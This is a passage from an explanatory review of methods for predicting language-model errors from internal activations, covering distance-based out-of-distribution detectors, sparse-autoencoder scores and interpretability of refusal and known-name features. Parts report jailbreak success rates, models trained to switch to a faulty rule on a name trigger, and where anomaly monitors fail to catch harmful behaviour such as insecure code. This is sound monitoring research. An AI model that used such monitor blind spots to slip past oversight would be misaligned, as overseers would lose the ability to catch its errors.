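so a distant activation is one with a low density under the normal data. To turn the distance into a warning, the researcher sets a threshold, for example the distance that only 1% of held-out normal inputs exceed. This takes no examples of errors, but it does take a fair number of normal inputs. For activations with 4,096 entries, $\Sigma$ contains about 8.4 million different values, and with fewer examples than entries it has no inverse at all unless the researcher simplifies it.

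An early use of Mahalanobis distance with language models was to reject requests that a digital assistant could not handle. In *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection* (2021), Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa, a model that classifies text rather than writing it, to recognise the 150 types of request in the CLINC150 dataset. They calculated a mean for each type and a shared covariance matrix, then scored each new request by its distance from the nearest mean. The AUROC for detecting unsupported requests was 0.984, compared with 0.971 for a score based on the classifier's highest probability. At a threshold that caught 95% of unsupported requests, the distance score wrongly rejected 6.8% of supported ones, compared with 11.6% for the probability score.

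Podolskiy and colleagues attribute the good results to the fine-tuning, which pulls requests of the same type into tight clusters. The remaining errors often involved unsupported requests that resembled supported ones. For instance, the assistant could send text messages but not read them out, and the detector accepted a request to read out a friend's text message.

### Comparing with a background

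In *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021) investigated why the Mahalanobis distance has trouble detecting unfamiliar inputs that resemble familiar ones. In a test with two similar collections of photographs, the activations for familiar and unfamiliar pictures differed along the 120 directions in which activations varied most, but hardly at all along the rest. The Mahalanobis distance adds up all the directions, so the uninformative ones obscured the difference.

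Their fix, the relative Mahalanobis distance, subtracts the squared distance to a second, broader cloud:

$$d_{\text{relative}}(h) = d_{\text{home}}(h)^2 - d_{\text{background}}(h)^2$$

Suppose both clouds are centred on zero. The home cloud has a variance of 1 in both entries, while the background has a variance of 9 in the first entry and 1 in the second. The points $(3, 0)$ and $(0, 3)$ both have a squared home distance of 9. Subtracting their squared background distances, 1 and 9, gives relative scores of 8 and 0. The first point is unusual for the home data but ordinary for the background, as one would expect of an input from a neighbouring topic. The second is equally unusual for both, so the two distances cancel.

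This cancelling can also cause a detector that uses only the relative distance to miss a very unfamiliar input. For example, the point $(0, 30)$ would also score 0.

With BERT before fine-tuning, the relative distance detected unsupported assistant requests with an AUROC of 0.920, compared with 0.755 for the plain distance. After fine-tuning on the supported requests, the two were nearly equal, at 0.976 for the relative distance and 0.979 for the plain one. Ren and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning removes most of the variation that the background distance would otherwise cancel. On a genomics benchmark, though, the relative distance was still better after fine-tuning, at 0.720 compared with 0.559.

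*Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (Ren, Luo and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to models that write text. The researchers fine-tuned PEGASUS, a summarisation model, on BBC news articles and averaged its activations over each input document. The home cloud came from 10,000 BBC articles and the background from 10,000 documents in C4, a large collection of web text. They also trained a logistic regression to separate the two sets, and compared these methods with perplexity, which is high when the model gave low probabilities to the words of its own summary. The table gives AUROCs for distinguishing other documents from BBC articles.

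| Documents | Perplexity of the summary | Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail articles | 0.424 | 0.651 | 0.828 | 0.997 |
| Articles from 38 news publishers | 0.665 | 0.799 | 0.930 | 0.959 |
| Reddit stories | 0.909 | 0.974 | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| Chat dialogues | 0.851 | 0.995 | 0.999 | 0.998 |

All three activation-based scores use only the input, so they can be computed before the model writes anything. Output confidence did worse than guessing on the CNN and Daily Mail articles, because the model on average gave higher probabilities to its summaries of these articles than to its summaries of BBC articles. A common failure on CNN articles was the summary "All images are copyrighted".

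The logistic regression was the best at spotting articles from other news sources, even though it had no examples from them. But it gave those articles and chat dialogues similar scores, whereas the relative distance placed the articles between familiar documents and the dialogues. This makes the relative distance more useful for accepting slightly unfamiliar documents while rejecting very unfamiliar ones.

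Bai and colleagues at Anthropic (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, applied the idea to a chat assistant. They treated ordinary requests for help as the familiar data and tested whether harmful requests stood out. A simplified relative distance detected harmful requests better than the plain Mahalanobis distance at every layer and model size they tried. But Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tried the same simplified distance in preliminary experiments on other tasks and dropped it because it did worse than the plain one.

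### Beyond one cloud

A single mean and covariance describe the data badly if normal inputs form several clusters. Suppose half of them lie near $-3$ and half near $3$ along some direction. The mean is 0 and the variance is about 9, so typical inputs have a distance of about 1, while a point at 0, where there are no normal inputs, has a distance of 0. Classifiers avoid this by using one mean per class, but a model that writes free text has no classes. *Rainproof* (2022) shows activations of this kind in translation models that received text in the wrong language.

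One alternative is the local outlier factor, which compares how densely activations are packed around a new activation with how densely they are packed around its neighbours. It makes no assumption about the overall shape of the cloud. In Johnston and colleagues' experiments, it was only slightly better than the Mahalanobis distance, with average AUROCs of 0.846 against 0.816 for one model and 0.762 against 0.741 for another.

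Averaging over tokens can also hide an unusual token. If 99 tokens in a document have a value of 0 and one has a value of 5, the average is only 0.05. *AP-OOD* replaces the average with attention pooling, which can give some tokens more weight than others, and reports better detection on summarisation and translation.

*From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (2026) instead treats each token the model writes as a classification over the whole vocabulary, so that scores designed for classifiers can be applied. Some of these scores require a lot of computation with tens of thousands of classes, so the paper compares the chosen token only with the most likely alternatives, then averages over the answer. The result is closer to output confidence than to a measure of unfamiliar inputs, and it can be computed only after the model has written an answer.

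None of these methods has replaced the original. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) still uses the Mahalanobis distance in a guardrail, a model that classifies prompts as safe or unsafe. It measures a prompt's distance from the mean of each class and flags the prompt if it is far from both. This is nearly the same as the 2021 method, but with two classes instead of 150.

### Counting surprising features

A newer approach first rewrites each activation in terms of features. The tool for this is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained on a model's activations. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, use the following version, where $x$ is the activation for one token:

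$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(Wx + b), \qquad \hat{x} = Dz$$

The first step computes a strength $z_i$ for every feature in a large dictionary, and the function ReLU replaces negative values with zero. In the second step, each column of $D$ is a direction in the model's activation space, and the SAE adds up these directions in proportion to the strengths to get an approximation $\hat{x}$ of the original. For Llama 3.1 8B, the activation has 4,096 entries and the dictionary has 65,536 features. Training minimises

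$$\lVert x - Dz \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

The first term penalises a poor approximation and the second penalises total feature strength, which drives most strengths to zero. For example, a dictionary with the directions $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$ can reproduce the activation $(3, 4)$ using the first two directions, with strengths of 3 and 4, or using the third alone, with a strength of 5. Training favours the third because 5 is less than the other total of 7. If the combination $(0.6, 0.8)$ comes up often in the data, it probably corresponds to something the model represents as a unit. Many features match recognisable concepts, including some that respond to known and unknown names, which the next section covers.

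Anomaly detection does not depend on what the features mean. An SAE trained on normal activations should be able to rebuild a normal activation from a few common features. For an abnormal one, it may need more features, or rarer ones, or fail to rebuild it properly. Suresh and colleagues combine these signs in an energy score:

$$F(x) = \frac{\lVert x - Dz \rVert^2}{s} + \sum_i z_i \log \frac{1 - p_i}{p_i}$$

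Here $s$ is the median reconstruction error on the SAE's training data, and $p_i$ is the share of training examples on which feature $i$ was active. Suppose the error is twice the median and two features are active. One was active on half of the training examples and has a strength of 2. The other was active on 1% and has a strength of 0.5. The score is

$$2 + 2 \times \log 1 + 0.5 \times \log 99 \approx 2 + 0 + 2.30 = 4.30$$

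A feature that is active on more than half of the examples lowers the score. Suresh and colleagues describe the second term as reflecting the number of active features, but the formula weights each feature by its strength, so one strong rare feature can raise the score more than many weak ones. The second term also seems to make up most of the score, since a typical reconstruction error adds only about 1, while the average score for ordinary text in their main experiment was 528.

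### Adding typos

To know what was new to the model, Suresh and colleagues trained a 25-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on TinyStories, simple stories written by GPT-4 that should contain no typos. They then added typos to new stories by swapping neighbouring letters, replacing a letter with one next to it on the keyboard, or changing capitals. The model read text one character at a time and the typos didn't change a word's length, so a misspelt word had the same number of tokens as the correct one.

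The number of different features active over a story rose almost linearly with the share of misspelt words, and was nearly 30% higher with a typo in every word than in clean text. The average energy score rose from 527.9 to 568.7 when half of the words had typos. It was also higher for modern poetry (558.0) and Shakespeare (600.4).

The next table gives the AUROC for telling stories with typos from clean ones.

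| Score | Typos in 20% of words | Typos in 80% of words |
|---|---|---|
| SAE energy score | 0.815 | 0.999 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.762 | 0.982 |
| Entropy | 0.573 | 0.784 |

The energy score detects lightly damaged text modestly better than the Mahalanobis distance does, and heavily damaged text barely better. The test covered only one small model and one kind of damage, so it is weak evidence that SAEs are generally better at recognising unfamiliar inputs.

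Another experiment supports the idea that the score measures how unfamiliar a text is to the model. The researchers divided the misspelt stories into ten groups by score and fine-tuned the model on each group separately. Training on the highest-energy group gave a loss on new misspelt text about 2.9% lower than training on the lowest-energy group. The difference was 1.6% for groups sorted by Mahalanobis distance and 0.1% for groups sorted by entropy. This is roughly the expected pattern, since a model should learn more from unfamiliar text, but the differences are small.

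### Do the scores predict which answers are wrong?

Suresh and colleagues also added typos to the multiple-choice questions in MMLU. With typos in 5% of the words, accuracy fell from 66.7% to 51.0% for Llama 3.1 8B, from 82.1% to 74.9% for GPT-4o mini, and from 91.3% to 86.5% for GPT-5-thinking-nano. The last of these, a small reasoning model, lost accuracy even though most of its written reasoning suggested that it had detected the typos. In Llama, the only one of the three whose activations are public, the number of active features rose with the number of typos.

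Llama's drop is surprisingly large, since a typo in one word out of twenty leaves most questions easy to read. On MMLU-CF, a version built to exclude questions that models may have trained on, the score fell only from 53.7% to 46.3%, even with typos in 75% of words. Models may have partly memorised the wording of the original questions, which would make small changes to those questions matter more. The 16-point figure is therefore a poor estimate of how a few typos affect answers in general.

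The count of active features is also harder to interpret for Llama than for the small model. Llama splits text into larger tokens, and a misspelt word often becomes several tokens instead of one, which gives features more opportunities to become active. Llama has also certainly trained on plenty of misspelt text, and the researchers accept that typos are less foreign to it.

The main limitation is that these results are averages over the whole test. As typos increase, accuracy falls and the number of active features rises, but this doesn't show that the questions with the most active features are the ones Llama gets wrong. Suresh and colleagues do not report the score's AUROC for detecting wrong answers on MMLU.

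A detector can recognise unfamiliar inputs perfectly and still predict errors poorly. If half of the questions were clean and half had typos in 5% of their words, then at Llama's accuracies about 60% of the wrong answers and 43% of the correct ones would be to questions with typos. A detector that recognised the questions with typos perfectly but had no other information would have an AUROC of 1 for typos but only 0.58 for errors. If every question had typos, it would do no better than guessing at predicting errors.

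The researchers come closest to predicting individual outcomes in an experiment with jailbreaks, prompts written to get round a model's refusals. Of 9,938 such prompts, 4,571 got Llama 3.1 8B to comply. A detector based on the number of extra active features separated successful from unsuccessful prompts with 67.8% accuracy, compared with 54% for always predicting failure. The signal is real but fairly weak, and complying with a harmful request is different from answering a question incorrectly.

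### Models trained to go wrong on cue

Mechanistic anomaly detection is the harder task of detecting that a model has started to work differently while the text looks much the same. Johnston and colleagues tested it on versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They trained the models to answer correctly when a prompt contained one of 16 names, such as Alice. When it contained one of 16 other names, such as Bob, the models were trained to follow a faulty rule that sometimes still gives the right answer.

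The detectors learned what was normal from easy questions with four of the Alice-type names. The researchers then tested them on hard questions with twelve other names of each type. In an earlier version of the task with only two names, a detector could succeed by recognising "Alice". Using more names made detection harder on nearly every task for Mistral, often by a lot, so the earlier results had partly come from recognising the name.

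The table gives AUROCs for telling Bob-type prompts from Alice-type prompts, using detectors fitted only to the easy Alice-type questions. Each detector's scores are combined across layers. The averages are over these detectors, and the best values are the highest any of them reached, chosen after seeing the results. Detectors that could also use the unlabelled test questions did modestly better on average.

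| Task | Mistral, average | Mistral, best | Llama, average | Llama, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.864 | 1.000 | 0.932 | 1.000 |
| Multiplication | 0.886 | 1.000 | 0.921 | 1.000 |
| City populations | 0.909 | 0.987 | 0.494 | 0.581 |
| Hemisphere of a city | 0.804 | 0.952 | 0.524 | 0.583 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.488 | 0.760 | 0.528 | 0.741 |

Detection was nearly perfect on arithmetic with the right method and unreliable elsewhere. The low values for Llama on the hemisphere questions don't count against the detectors, because the model never learned to treat the two types of name differently there, so there was no difference to detect. It did learn to do so on populations and sentiment, but detection still mostly failed. In the population data, the correct answers were all "true" on the easy Alice questions and all "false" on the hard ones. That could make every test question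 look abnormal, although detectors on Mistral worked with the same data.

Performance depended more on the task than on the detector. Counting SAE features that had never been active on the trusted questions gave an average AUROC of 0.737 for Llama, compared with 0.741 for the Mahalanobis distance. The two methods' results had a correlation of 0.99 across tasks and layers. Detectors that estimated how much each part of the network influenced the answer were less similar to the rest and worse overall, but they sometimes did modestly better than chance where distances between activations failed completely.

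A detector of errors should react when the faulty rule gives a wrong answer, but not when it happens to give the right one. The Mahalanobis distance did slightly better on questions where the rule gave the right answer, with AUROCs of 0.828 compared with 0.790 for Mistral and 0.750 compared with 0.712 for Llama. It was evidently detecting the context that the name creates, whether or not the answer was wrong. This served the purpose of Johnston and colleagues, who wanted to know when a model uses a faulty method, but an operator who read each alarm as a sign of a wrong answer would often be mistaken.

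### Unusual inputs and wrong answers

Harmless inputs can look abnormal to a detector. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) tested whether monitors could catch kinds of harmful model behaviour they had not been trained to recognise. A Mahalanobis detector wrongly flagged 98.4% of harmless Swahili inputs. After the researchers added just 20 harmless Swahili examples to the reference data, it flagged 7.6% and still caught about as much harmful behaviour as before. Such false alarms can therefore be fixed with few examples once someone has noticed them and checked that the inputs are harmless, but an operator would have to do this for each new language, format or subject.

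The same study also found that even the best detectors caught very little of the harmful behaviour in some datasets, including one of insecure computer code. Insecure code can look much like any other code, so the activations it produces may not be unusual enough to detect.

An input from a different source can still be familiar to the model. Ren, Luo and colleagues also tested a model trained to translate between English and French, and counted legal texts as out-of-distribution because they came from another collection. None of the detectors could distinguish these texts from in-distribution data, and the relative Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of only 0.389. But the legal texts shared much of their vocabulary with the training data and the model translated them well, so the detectors were arguably right to treat them as familiar.

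Ren, Luo and colleagues had people rate the summaries, which provides the most direct evidence on whether distance predicts quality. They compared the input's relative distance with these ratings using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if two scores put the summaries in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The correlation between low distance and a high rating was 0.336 across BBC articles, CNN and Daily Mail articles, Reddit stories and chat dialogues combined, but 0.015 within the BBC articles alone. The distance helped to identify which kinds of document the model handled badly, but was almost no help in predicting which BBC articles it would summarise badly.

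Perplexity had the opposite strengths. Its correlation with the ratings was 0.256 within the BBC articles but only 0.068 within the chat dialogues. Combining perplexity with the input and output distances raised the correlation on all the documents together from 0.300 to 0.422. This is a good reason to use distance as a second signal alongside output confidence, mainly where inputs are likely to be mixed.

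Distance from normal activations can also miss errors in familiar-looking text. Li (2022), in *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models*, fitted Gaussian distributions to the activations at each layer of three older language models, then used them to score how unusual the activations were for normal sentences and for sentences that contained an error. In RoBERTa, grammatical errors generally raised the score from an earlier layer than errors of meaning did. Violations of common sense did not raise it at any layer. The models' own word probabilities generally identified the faulty sentence better than the Gaussian score did, by a wider margin for errors of meaning and common sense. So the models had some information about these errors that the Gaussian score did not capture.

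## What in the model produces the signal?

A probe can show that activations contain information about errors, but not that the model uses this information. For example, the activations for a question about a recent event probably encode the year it mentions. A probe could predict errors from the year even if the year had no effect on how the model answers. Researchers test what a model uses by changing its activations and checking whether its responses change. These experiments have identified features that respond to familiar or unfamiliar names and influence whether a model answers or declines. The evidence is much weaker for features that determine whether an answer is correct.

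### Decodable information and used information

*A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models* (2025) describes this as a move from asking whether information is present to asking whether a component contributes to a behaviour. Steering and ablation both test the contribution of a direction $d$, which here has length 1:

$$\text{steering: } h \to h + \alpha d \qquad\qquad \text{ablation: } h \to h - (h \cdot d)\,d$$

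Suppose $d = (0.6, 0.8)$ and the activation is $h = (2, 1)$, so $h \cdot d = 2$. Steering with $\alpha = 3$ gives $(3.8, 3.4)$ and raises the dot product to 5. Ablation gives $(0.8, -0.6)$ and lowers it to 0. If steering makes the model decline to answer, then more activity along $d$ is enough to cause refusals. If ablation stops the model from declining, its refusals depended on that activity.

A third method, activation patching, copies an activation from one run of the model into another. Suppose a model answers "Paris" to a normal prompt but "Rome" to a corrupted version. If copying one component's activation from the normal run restores "Paris", that component contributes to the answer.

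A very large change to the activations can put the model into a state that no ordinary prompt would produce, where almost anything might alter its output. Careful studies therefore compare changes along the chosen direction with changes of the same size along random directions.

*Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) reviews earlier work in which linear probes could sometimes extract the correct answer from hidden states when the model gave a wrong one. One proposed explanation is that another mechanism overrides the correct answer. Another is a mismatch between the early layers that encode a fact and the later layers that produce the output. In both cases, the model encodes the correct answer, but that information does not determine its output. This could also explain why Roy and colleagues fixed no errors by steering along probe directions, although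 a missing fact would explain that too.

### Features for known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for features that indicate whether a model can recall facts about something. They asked the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2, Google's family of open-weight models, for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs from the public database Wikidata. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got them all wrong, and discarded the cases in between. These labels reflect what the model can recall rather than how famous the name is, but they are approximate because a model can guess a fact correctly.

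The researchers then applied sparse autoencoders to the activation at the last token of each name. They scored each feature $j$ as a detector of unknown names by

$$s_j = \min_t \left( f^{\,\text{unknown}}_{j,t} - f^{\,\text{known}}_{j,t} \right)$$

where $f_{j,t}$ is the share of names of type $t$ on which the feature is active. Suppose a feature is active on 90% of unknown players and 5% of known ones, a difference of 0.85, but its difference for songs is only 0.30. Its score can be at most 0.30, so a feature with a difference of 0.60 for all four types would beat it. Swapping the two shares gives the score for detecting known names. The researchers also excluded features that were active on more than 2% of random tokens.

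The best features were in the middle layers. In Gemma 2 2B, the top feature for unknown names was active on the invented player Wilson Brown, the film "20 Angry Men" and the Beatles song "Turquoise Submarine". The top feature for known names was active on LeBron James, "12 Angry Men" and "Yellow Submarine". Misspelling Michael Jordan as "Michael Joordan" activated the unknown-name feature. Unknown-name features were also more often active on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended.

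To test whether the chat version of the model uses these features, the researchers asked it 100 questions about unknown names and steered its activations from the last token of the name onwards. Strengthening the unknown-name feature in Gemma 2 2B made the model decline almost every time, for all four types of name. It also made the model decline a question about a well-known basketball player. Strengthening the known-name feature only slightly reduced the number of refusals on average, though it did make the model invent an answer about Wilson Brown, whom it had previously declined to discuss.

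Refusals fell sharply when the researchers changed the model's weights so that no component could write along the unknown-name feature's direction. This ablation is better evidence than the steering that refusals depend on the feature, because the steering was very strong, at about twice the size of the activations themselves. The researchers also compared the steering with ten random features. The results were similar but weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

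The sparse autoencoders were trained on the base model, before chat training, yet their features affected the chat model's refusals. Ferrando and colleagues suggest that chat training reused an existing mechanism. This is plausible because distinguishing names it has learned facts about from other names already helps a model predict text.

### Attention to the name

Ferrando and colleagues also examined how Gemma 2 retrieves facts. Early attention heads gather the parts of a name at its last token. Later heads, which they call attribute-extraction heads, move facts about the named entity from there to the end of the prompt, where the answer starts.

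Two of these later heads in Gemma 2 2B attended more to known names than to unknown ones. Strengthening the unknown-name feature reduced their attention even when the name was known, while strengthening the known-name feature increased it. The effect was smaller in the 9B model, at least for unknown-name features.

An attention head gives each earlier token a score and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. Suppose there are only two tokens, the name with a score of 2 and another with a score of 0. The name then gets a weight of $e^2/(e^2 + 1) \approx 0.88$. If the unknown-name feature lowers the name's score to 0.5, its weight falls to about 0.62, and less information about the name reaches the end of the prompt.

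Recognition therefore affects both how the model retrieves facts and whether it declines to answer. But the experiments do not show that the reduced attention causes the refusals. Strengthening the unknown-name feature could trigger refusals and weaken retrieval through separate mechanisms.

The features had much less effect when the researchers asked the model directly whether it was sure it knew a name. The model tended towards "yes" even for unknown names, and steering only somewhat changed how strongly it favored "yes" or "no". A model's answers about its own knowledge may therefore be a poor guide to its recognition features.

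A monitor also needs to identify questions that the model will try to answer but get wrong. Ferrando and colleagues searched for this signal in Gemma 2B, an earlier model, using the activation just before the answer and excluding questions the model declined. One feature distinguished correct from incorrect answers with an AUROC of 0.732. In ordinary text, it was active on phrases about undisclosed or unknown information, such as a fire whose cause is still under investigation. This hints that some of the error signal corresponds to a recognisable concept, but the evidence is only correlational because they did not report steering or removing the feature.

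### Declining by default

Claude 3.5 Haiku appears to use a related mechanism. Lindsey and colleagues traced it by training a substitute for the model's MLPs, made of 30 million features, and following how those features influenced one another on a particular prompt. The substitute only approximates the model, so they tested their account by changing features in Claude itself. Their method takes the model's attention patterns as given, so it doesn't explain the kind of change in attention that Ferrando and colleagues observed in Gemma.

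In a conversation, Claude declines to name a sport for the fictional Michael Batkin but answers correctly for the basketball player Michael Jordan. Lindsey and colleagues explain the difference as follows:

1. The formatting of a conversation activates "can't answer" features, apparently whatever the question is. These promote an apology.
2. A person's name activates "unknown name" features, again apparently by default, which strengthen the "can't answer" features.
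3. If the model recognises the name, features specific to that person activate "known entity" and "known answer" features. These suppress the features that promote declining.
4. Meanwhile, the word "sport" promotes the name of a sport. For Jordan, features specific to him also promote "basketball". The model answers if these influences outweigh the push to apologise.

When the researchers strengthened the "known answer" features in the Batkin prompt, Claude named a seemingly random sport. Weakening them in the Jordan prompt sometimes produced words such as "Underspecified" instead of "Basketball".

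The circuit may also explain Claude's false answer about Andrej Karpathy's papers. Several "known answer" features were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Jordan, and suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline to answer. None were active for Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher, and activating them made the model invent a paper.

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that the conversation formatting adds 5 to the push to decline, an unfamiliar name adds 3, and the model declines if the total is above 4. Batkin's total is 8, so the model declines. If recognising Jordan cancels the 3 and subtracts another 5, his total is 0 and the model answers. Weaker recognition of Karpathy might cancel the 3 but subtract only 2, leaving a total of 3, so the model answers whether or not it can name one of his papers.

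The error therefore occurs when the model recognises a person but lacks the particular fact. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, says such errors occur when the model recognises a name but has no other information about the person. That description does not quite fit Karpathy, because the model's wrong guess was a paper from his own field. Lindsey and colleagues are more careful, saying it is unclear whether the mechanism reflects a deeper awareness of what the model knows or just a plausible guess based on the names involved.

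Contrary to expectation, activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make Claude decline the Jordan question. The interventions also had to be large compared with the features' normal activity, which suggests that the researchers have found only part of the mechanism.

The evidence also covers very few prompts. The account of hallucinations rests mainly on four names, and the researchers say their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose the published examples from these successes, and each accounts for only a small part of the model's computation. According to Anthropic, understanding that computation takes a person a few hours, even for a prompt of a few dozen words. The circuit is good evidence that this mechanism can produce a hallucination, but not that it produces most of them.

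### Refusal features but no confabulation feature

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) found a different pattern in Qwen3-1.7B, an open-weight model. Kazei uses "confabulation" to mean a confident wrong answer. Of 784 factual questions, the model answered 235 correctly and 402 incorrectly, and declined 147. All the questions it declined were about events after its training data ended, and nearly all questions about such events named a year.

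A probe on the last token of the prompt predicted whether the model would decline or give a wrong answer. It was 7.4 percentage points more accurate than the best classifier that didn't use activations, and 16.3 points more accurate for Gemma 2 2B. For Llama 3.2 3B, the difference was only 2.2 points, within the variation between test splits. Predicting whether Qwen's answer would be correct was harder, and activations improved accuracy by at most 3 points.

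Kazei then searched the 32,768 features of a sparse autoencoder. One feature was active on every refusal and promoted the word "As", the usual first word of these refusals ("As of my knowledge cutoff in 2023"). Others responded to apologetic, official or polite language. The features most associated with wrong answers matched topics, phrasing and answer formats. Kazei concludes that Qwen has a recognisable state for refusal, while confabulation is an ordinary attempt to answer without the necessary fact.

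That conclusion is limited by the search, which covered one dictionary at one layer. The dictionary was trained on the base model and captured about half of the variation in the activations. A confabulation feature could exist elsewhere, or several features could carry the signal together.

Kazei also steered the model along the refusal probe's direction, using 30 questions for each type of original response. The table gives the results, with steering strengths relative to the average size of the activations.

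| Original response | What happened | Away from refusal (1.2) | No steering | Towards refusal (0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | Opened like a refusal | 0% | 10% | 97% |
| Wrong answer | Declined overall | 10% | 0% | 30% |
| Refusal | Declined overall | 17% | 100% | 100% |
| Refusal | Gave a wrong answer | 77% | 0% | 0% |
| Correct answer | Answered correctly | 93% | 100% | 57% |

Steering towards refusal nearly always changed the opening words, but the model often went on to answer. Making it begin with a refusal phrase, without steering, also led it to decline about a third of these questions. The direction therefore seems to control mainly how the response opens.

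Steering the model away from refusal mostly turned refusals into wrong answers, so the model had mostly not been refusing questions it could have answered correctly. Nearly all the correct answers stayed correct under this steering, compared with only 57% when the model was steered towards refusal.

In Gemma 2 2B, steering at 0.3 to 0.9 times the size of the activations turned 30 to 40% of wrong answers into refusals, compared with 3 to 20% for random directions. Much stronger steering turned 87% into refusals. In Qwen, a random direction also removed some refusals at a high strength, so results from very strong steering need particular caution. Steering Qwen along a direction associated with correct answers had no comparable effect. The few changes were similar in both directions and mostly involved the same few borderline questions.

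Kazei argues that Qwen tries to answer by default, whereas Claude and Gemma decline by default and answer only when they recognise the name. The evidence for declining by default is clearer in Claude than in Gemma, where it is unclear from the experiments which default the model has. Removing the unknown-name direction made Gemma answer more often, as expected if answering were its default. But this result would also fit declining by default if the unknown-name signal were active for any name until the model recognised it, as Lindsey and colleagues propose for Claude.

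Post-training may explain some of the differences between models. On PopQA, another set of factual questions, activations improved the prediction of correct answers by 24.9 percentage points for Llama 3.2 3B but only 4.4 points for Qwen3-1.7B. The improvement was just 5.8 points for a larger, 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, so size is probably not the main reason. Llama 3's developers trained it to decline questions that it had answered confidently but incorrectly, and Kazei suggests that this strengthened the signal. This is plausible, but the two families differ in too many other ways to test it with these models.

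### Does the signal come from recalling the fact?

A model might estimate its chance of being right in a separate part of the network, or the estimate might be a by-product of trying to recall the answer. Teplica, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested the second idea in *SCIURus*. They trained probes to predict P(IK), the probability that the model knows the answer, from the last layer's activations at the end of the question, using eight models of 2 to 13 billion parameters and five datasets that mostly require factual recall.

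For causal tracing, they ran each question normally, then replaced the embeddings of the name with zeros. In further runs with the zeros still in place, they restored the normal activation at one location at a time. They measured the model's probability $m$ for the first token of the correct answer and the probe's prediction $p$. If the same parts of the network produce both, each restoration should recover the same fraction of each:

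$$\frac{m_{\text{restored}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}}{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{corrupted}}} \approx \frac{p_{\text{restored}} - p_{\text{corrupted}}}{p_{\text{clean}} - p_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

Suppose removing the name lowers $m$ from 0.8 to 0.2 and $p$ from 0.7 to 0.3. A restoration that raises $m$ to 0.5 recovers half of its loss, so it should also recover half of the loss in $p$, raising it to 0.5.

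The model's accuracy and the probe's prediction largely responded to the same restorations, and to setting the outputs of whole layers to zero. Teplica and colleagues call this strong evidence for shared circuits. The agreement makes a completely separate confidence mechanism less likely, but some agreement was inevitable because both measures depend on the name that the researchers removed.

The two measures can move in opposite directions. For a question about who owns Google Street View, restoring the token "Google" raised the probe's confidence but lowered the probability of the correct answer, which is also "Google". The researchers often saw this when the answer appeared in the question.

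The tracing also excluded questions that the model got confidently wrong, because there is no correct answer to restore. Those are the errors a monitor most needs to catch. The probe is also not part of the model, so changing the activations it reads can show where its signal comes from, but not whether the model uses that signal to decide whether to answer.

In *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) instead measured the model's own judgment of whether it could answer correctly, by asking it and comparing the probabilities of "yes" and "no". In Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, restoring activations affected this judgment most in later layers, about two-thirds of the way through the 7B model. An earlier study of other models had located factual recall about a third of the way through. The researchers take the difference as a sign that the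 judgment is an assessment of what the model knows and not part of recall. But choosing "yes" or "no" is also a step towards the output, which would tend to happen in later layers anyway.

This result does not necessarily conflict with that of Teplica and colleagues. A model could compute a recall signal in earlier layers, where a probe's prediction originates, and turn it into a written judgment later.

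Training experiments show more clearly that a model's knowledge and its judgment of that knowledge can change separately. Fu and colleagues fine-tuned seven models on factual answers. All seven became more accurate, but in six the yes-or-no judgment became worse at predicting which questions the model would get right. The largest drop in AUROC was in Qwen2.5-3B, from 0.739 to 0.519. Training on the judgment afterwards raised its AUROC above the original level in every model and kept most of the gain in accuracy.

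Part of the damage may come from how the models learned the new facts. In a separate experiment, ordinary fine-tuning raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on the trivia questions it trained on from 68.0% to 87.4%, but lowered its accuracy on new ones from 67.2% to 54.6%. Even so, operators can't assume that a fine-tuned model will accurately judge what it now knows.

### Features that reduce confidence

Output confidence may also depend on features that adjust the probabilities shortly before the model chooses a token. Lindsey and colleagues often found late-layer features that become active just before a likely token but lower its score. One such feature lowers the probability of "Austin" when it is the likely next word.

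Suppose the most likely token has a probability of 0.9, and one of these features lowers that token's score by 1 while leaving the other scores unchanged. The token's probability falls to $0.9e^{-1}/(0.9e^{-1} + 0.1) \approx 0.77$. The model would still choose the same token under greedy decoding, but a monitor based on output confidence would give the answer a higher risk score.

Lindsey and colleagues suspect that these features regulate confidence, and they cite related results for individual neurons. They are unsure exactly what the features do or why they are so common. The observation does not link the features to hallucinations, because lowering a likely token's score could be just as useful when the token is correct.

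### Declining and being wrong

The causal evidence mainly concerns whether a model tries to answer. It is strongest for factual questions about named people and things in Gemma 2 2B, with weaker support from Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B and a few case studies in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In Qwen3-1.7B, steering gives better control over how a refusal opens than over whether the model completes it. There is little comparable evidence for mathematics, code or long reasoning, where recognising a name would rarely be enough to predict success.

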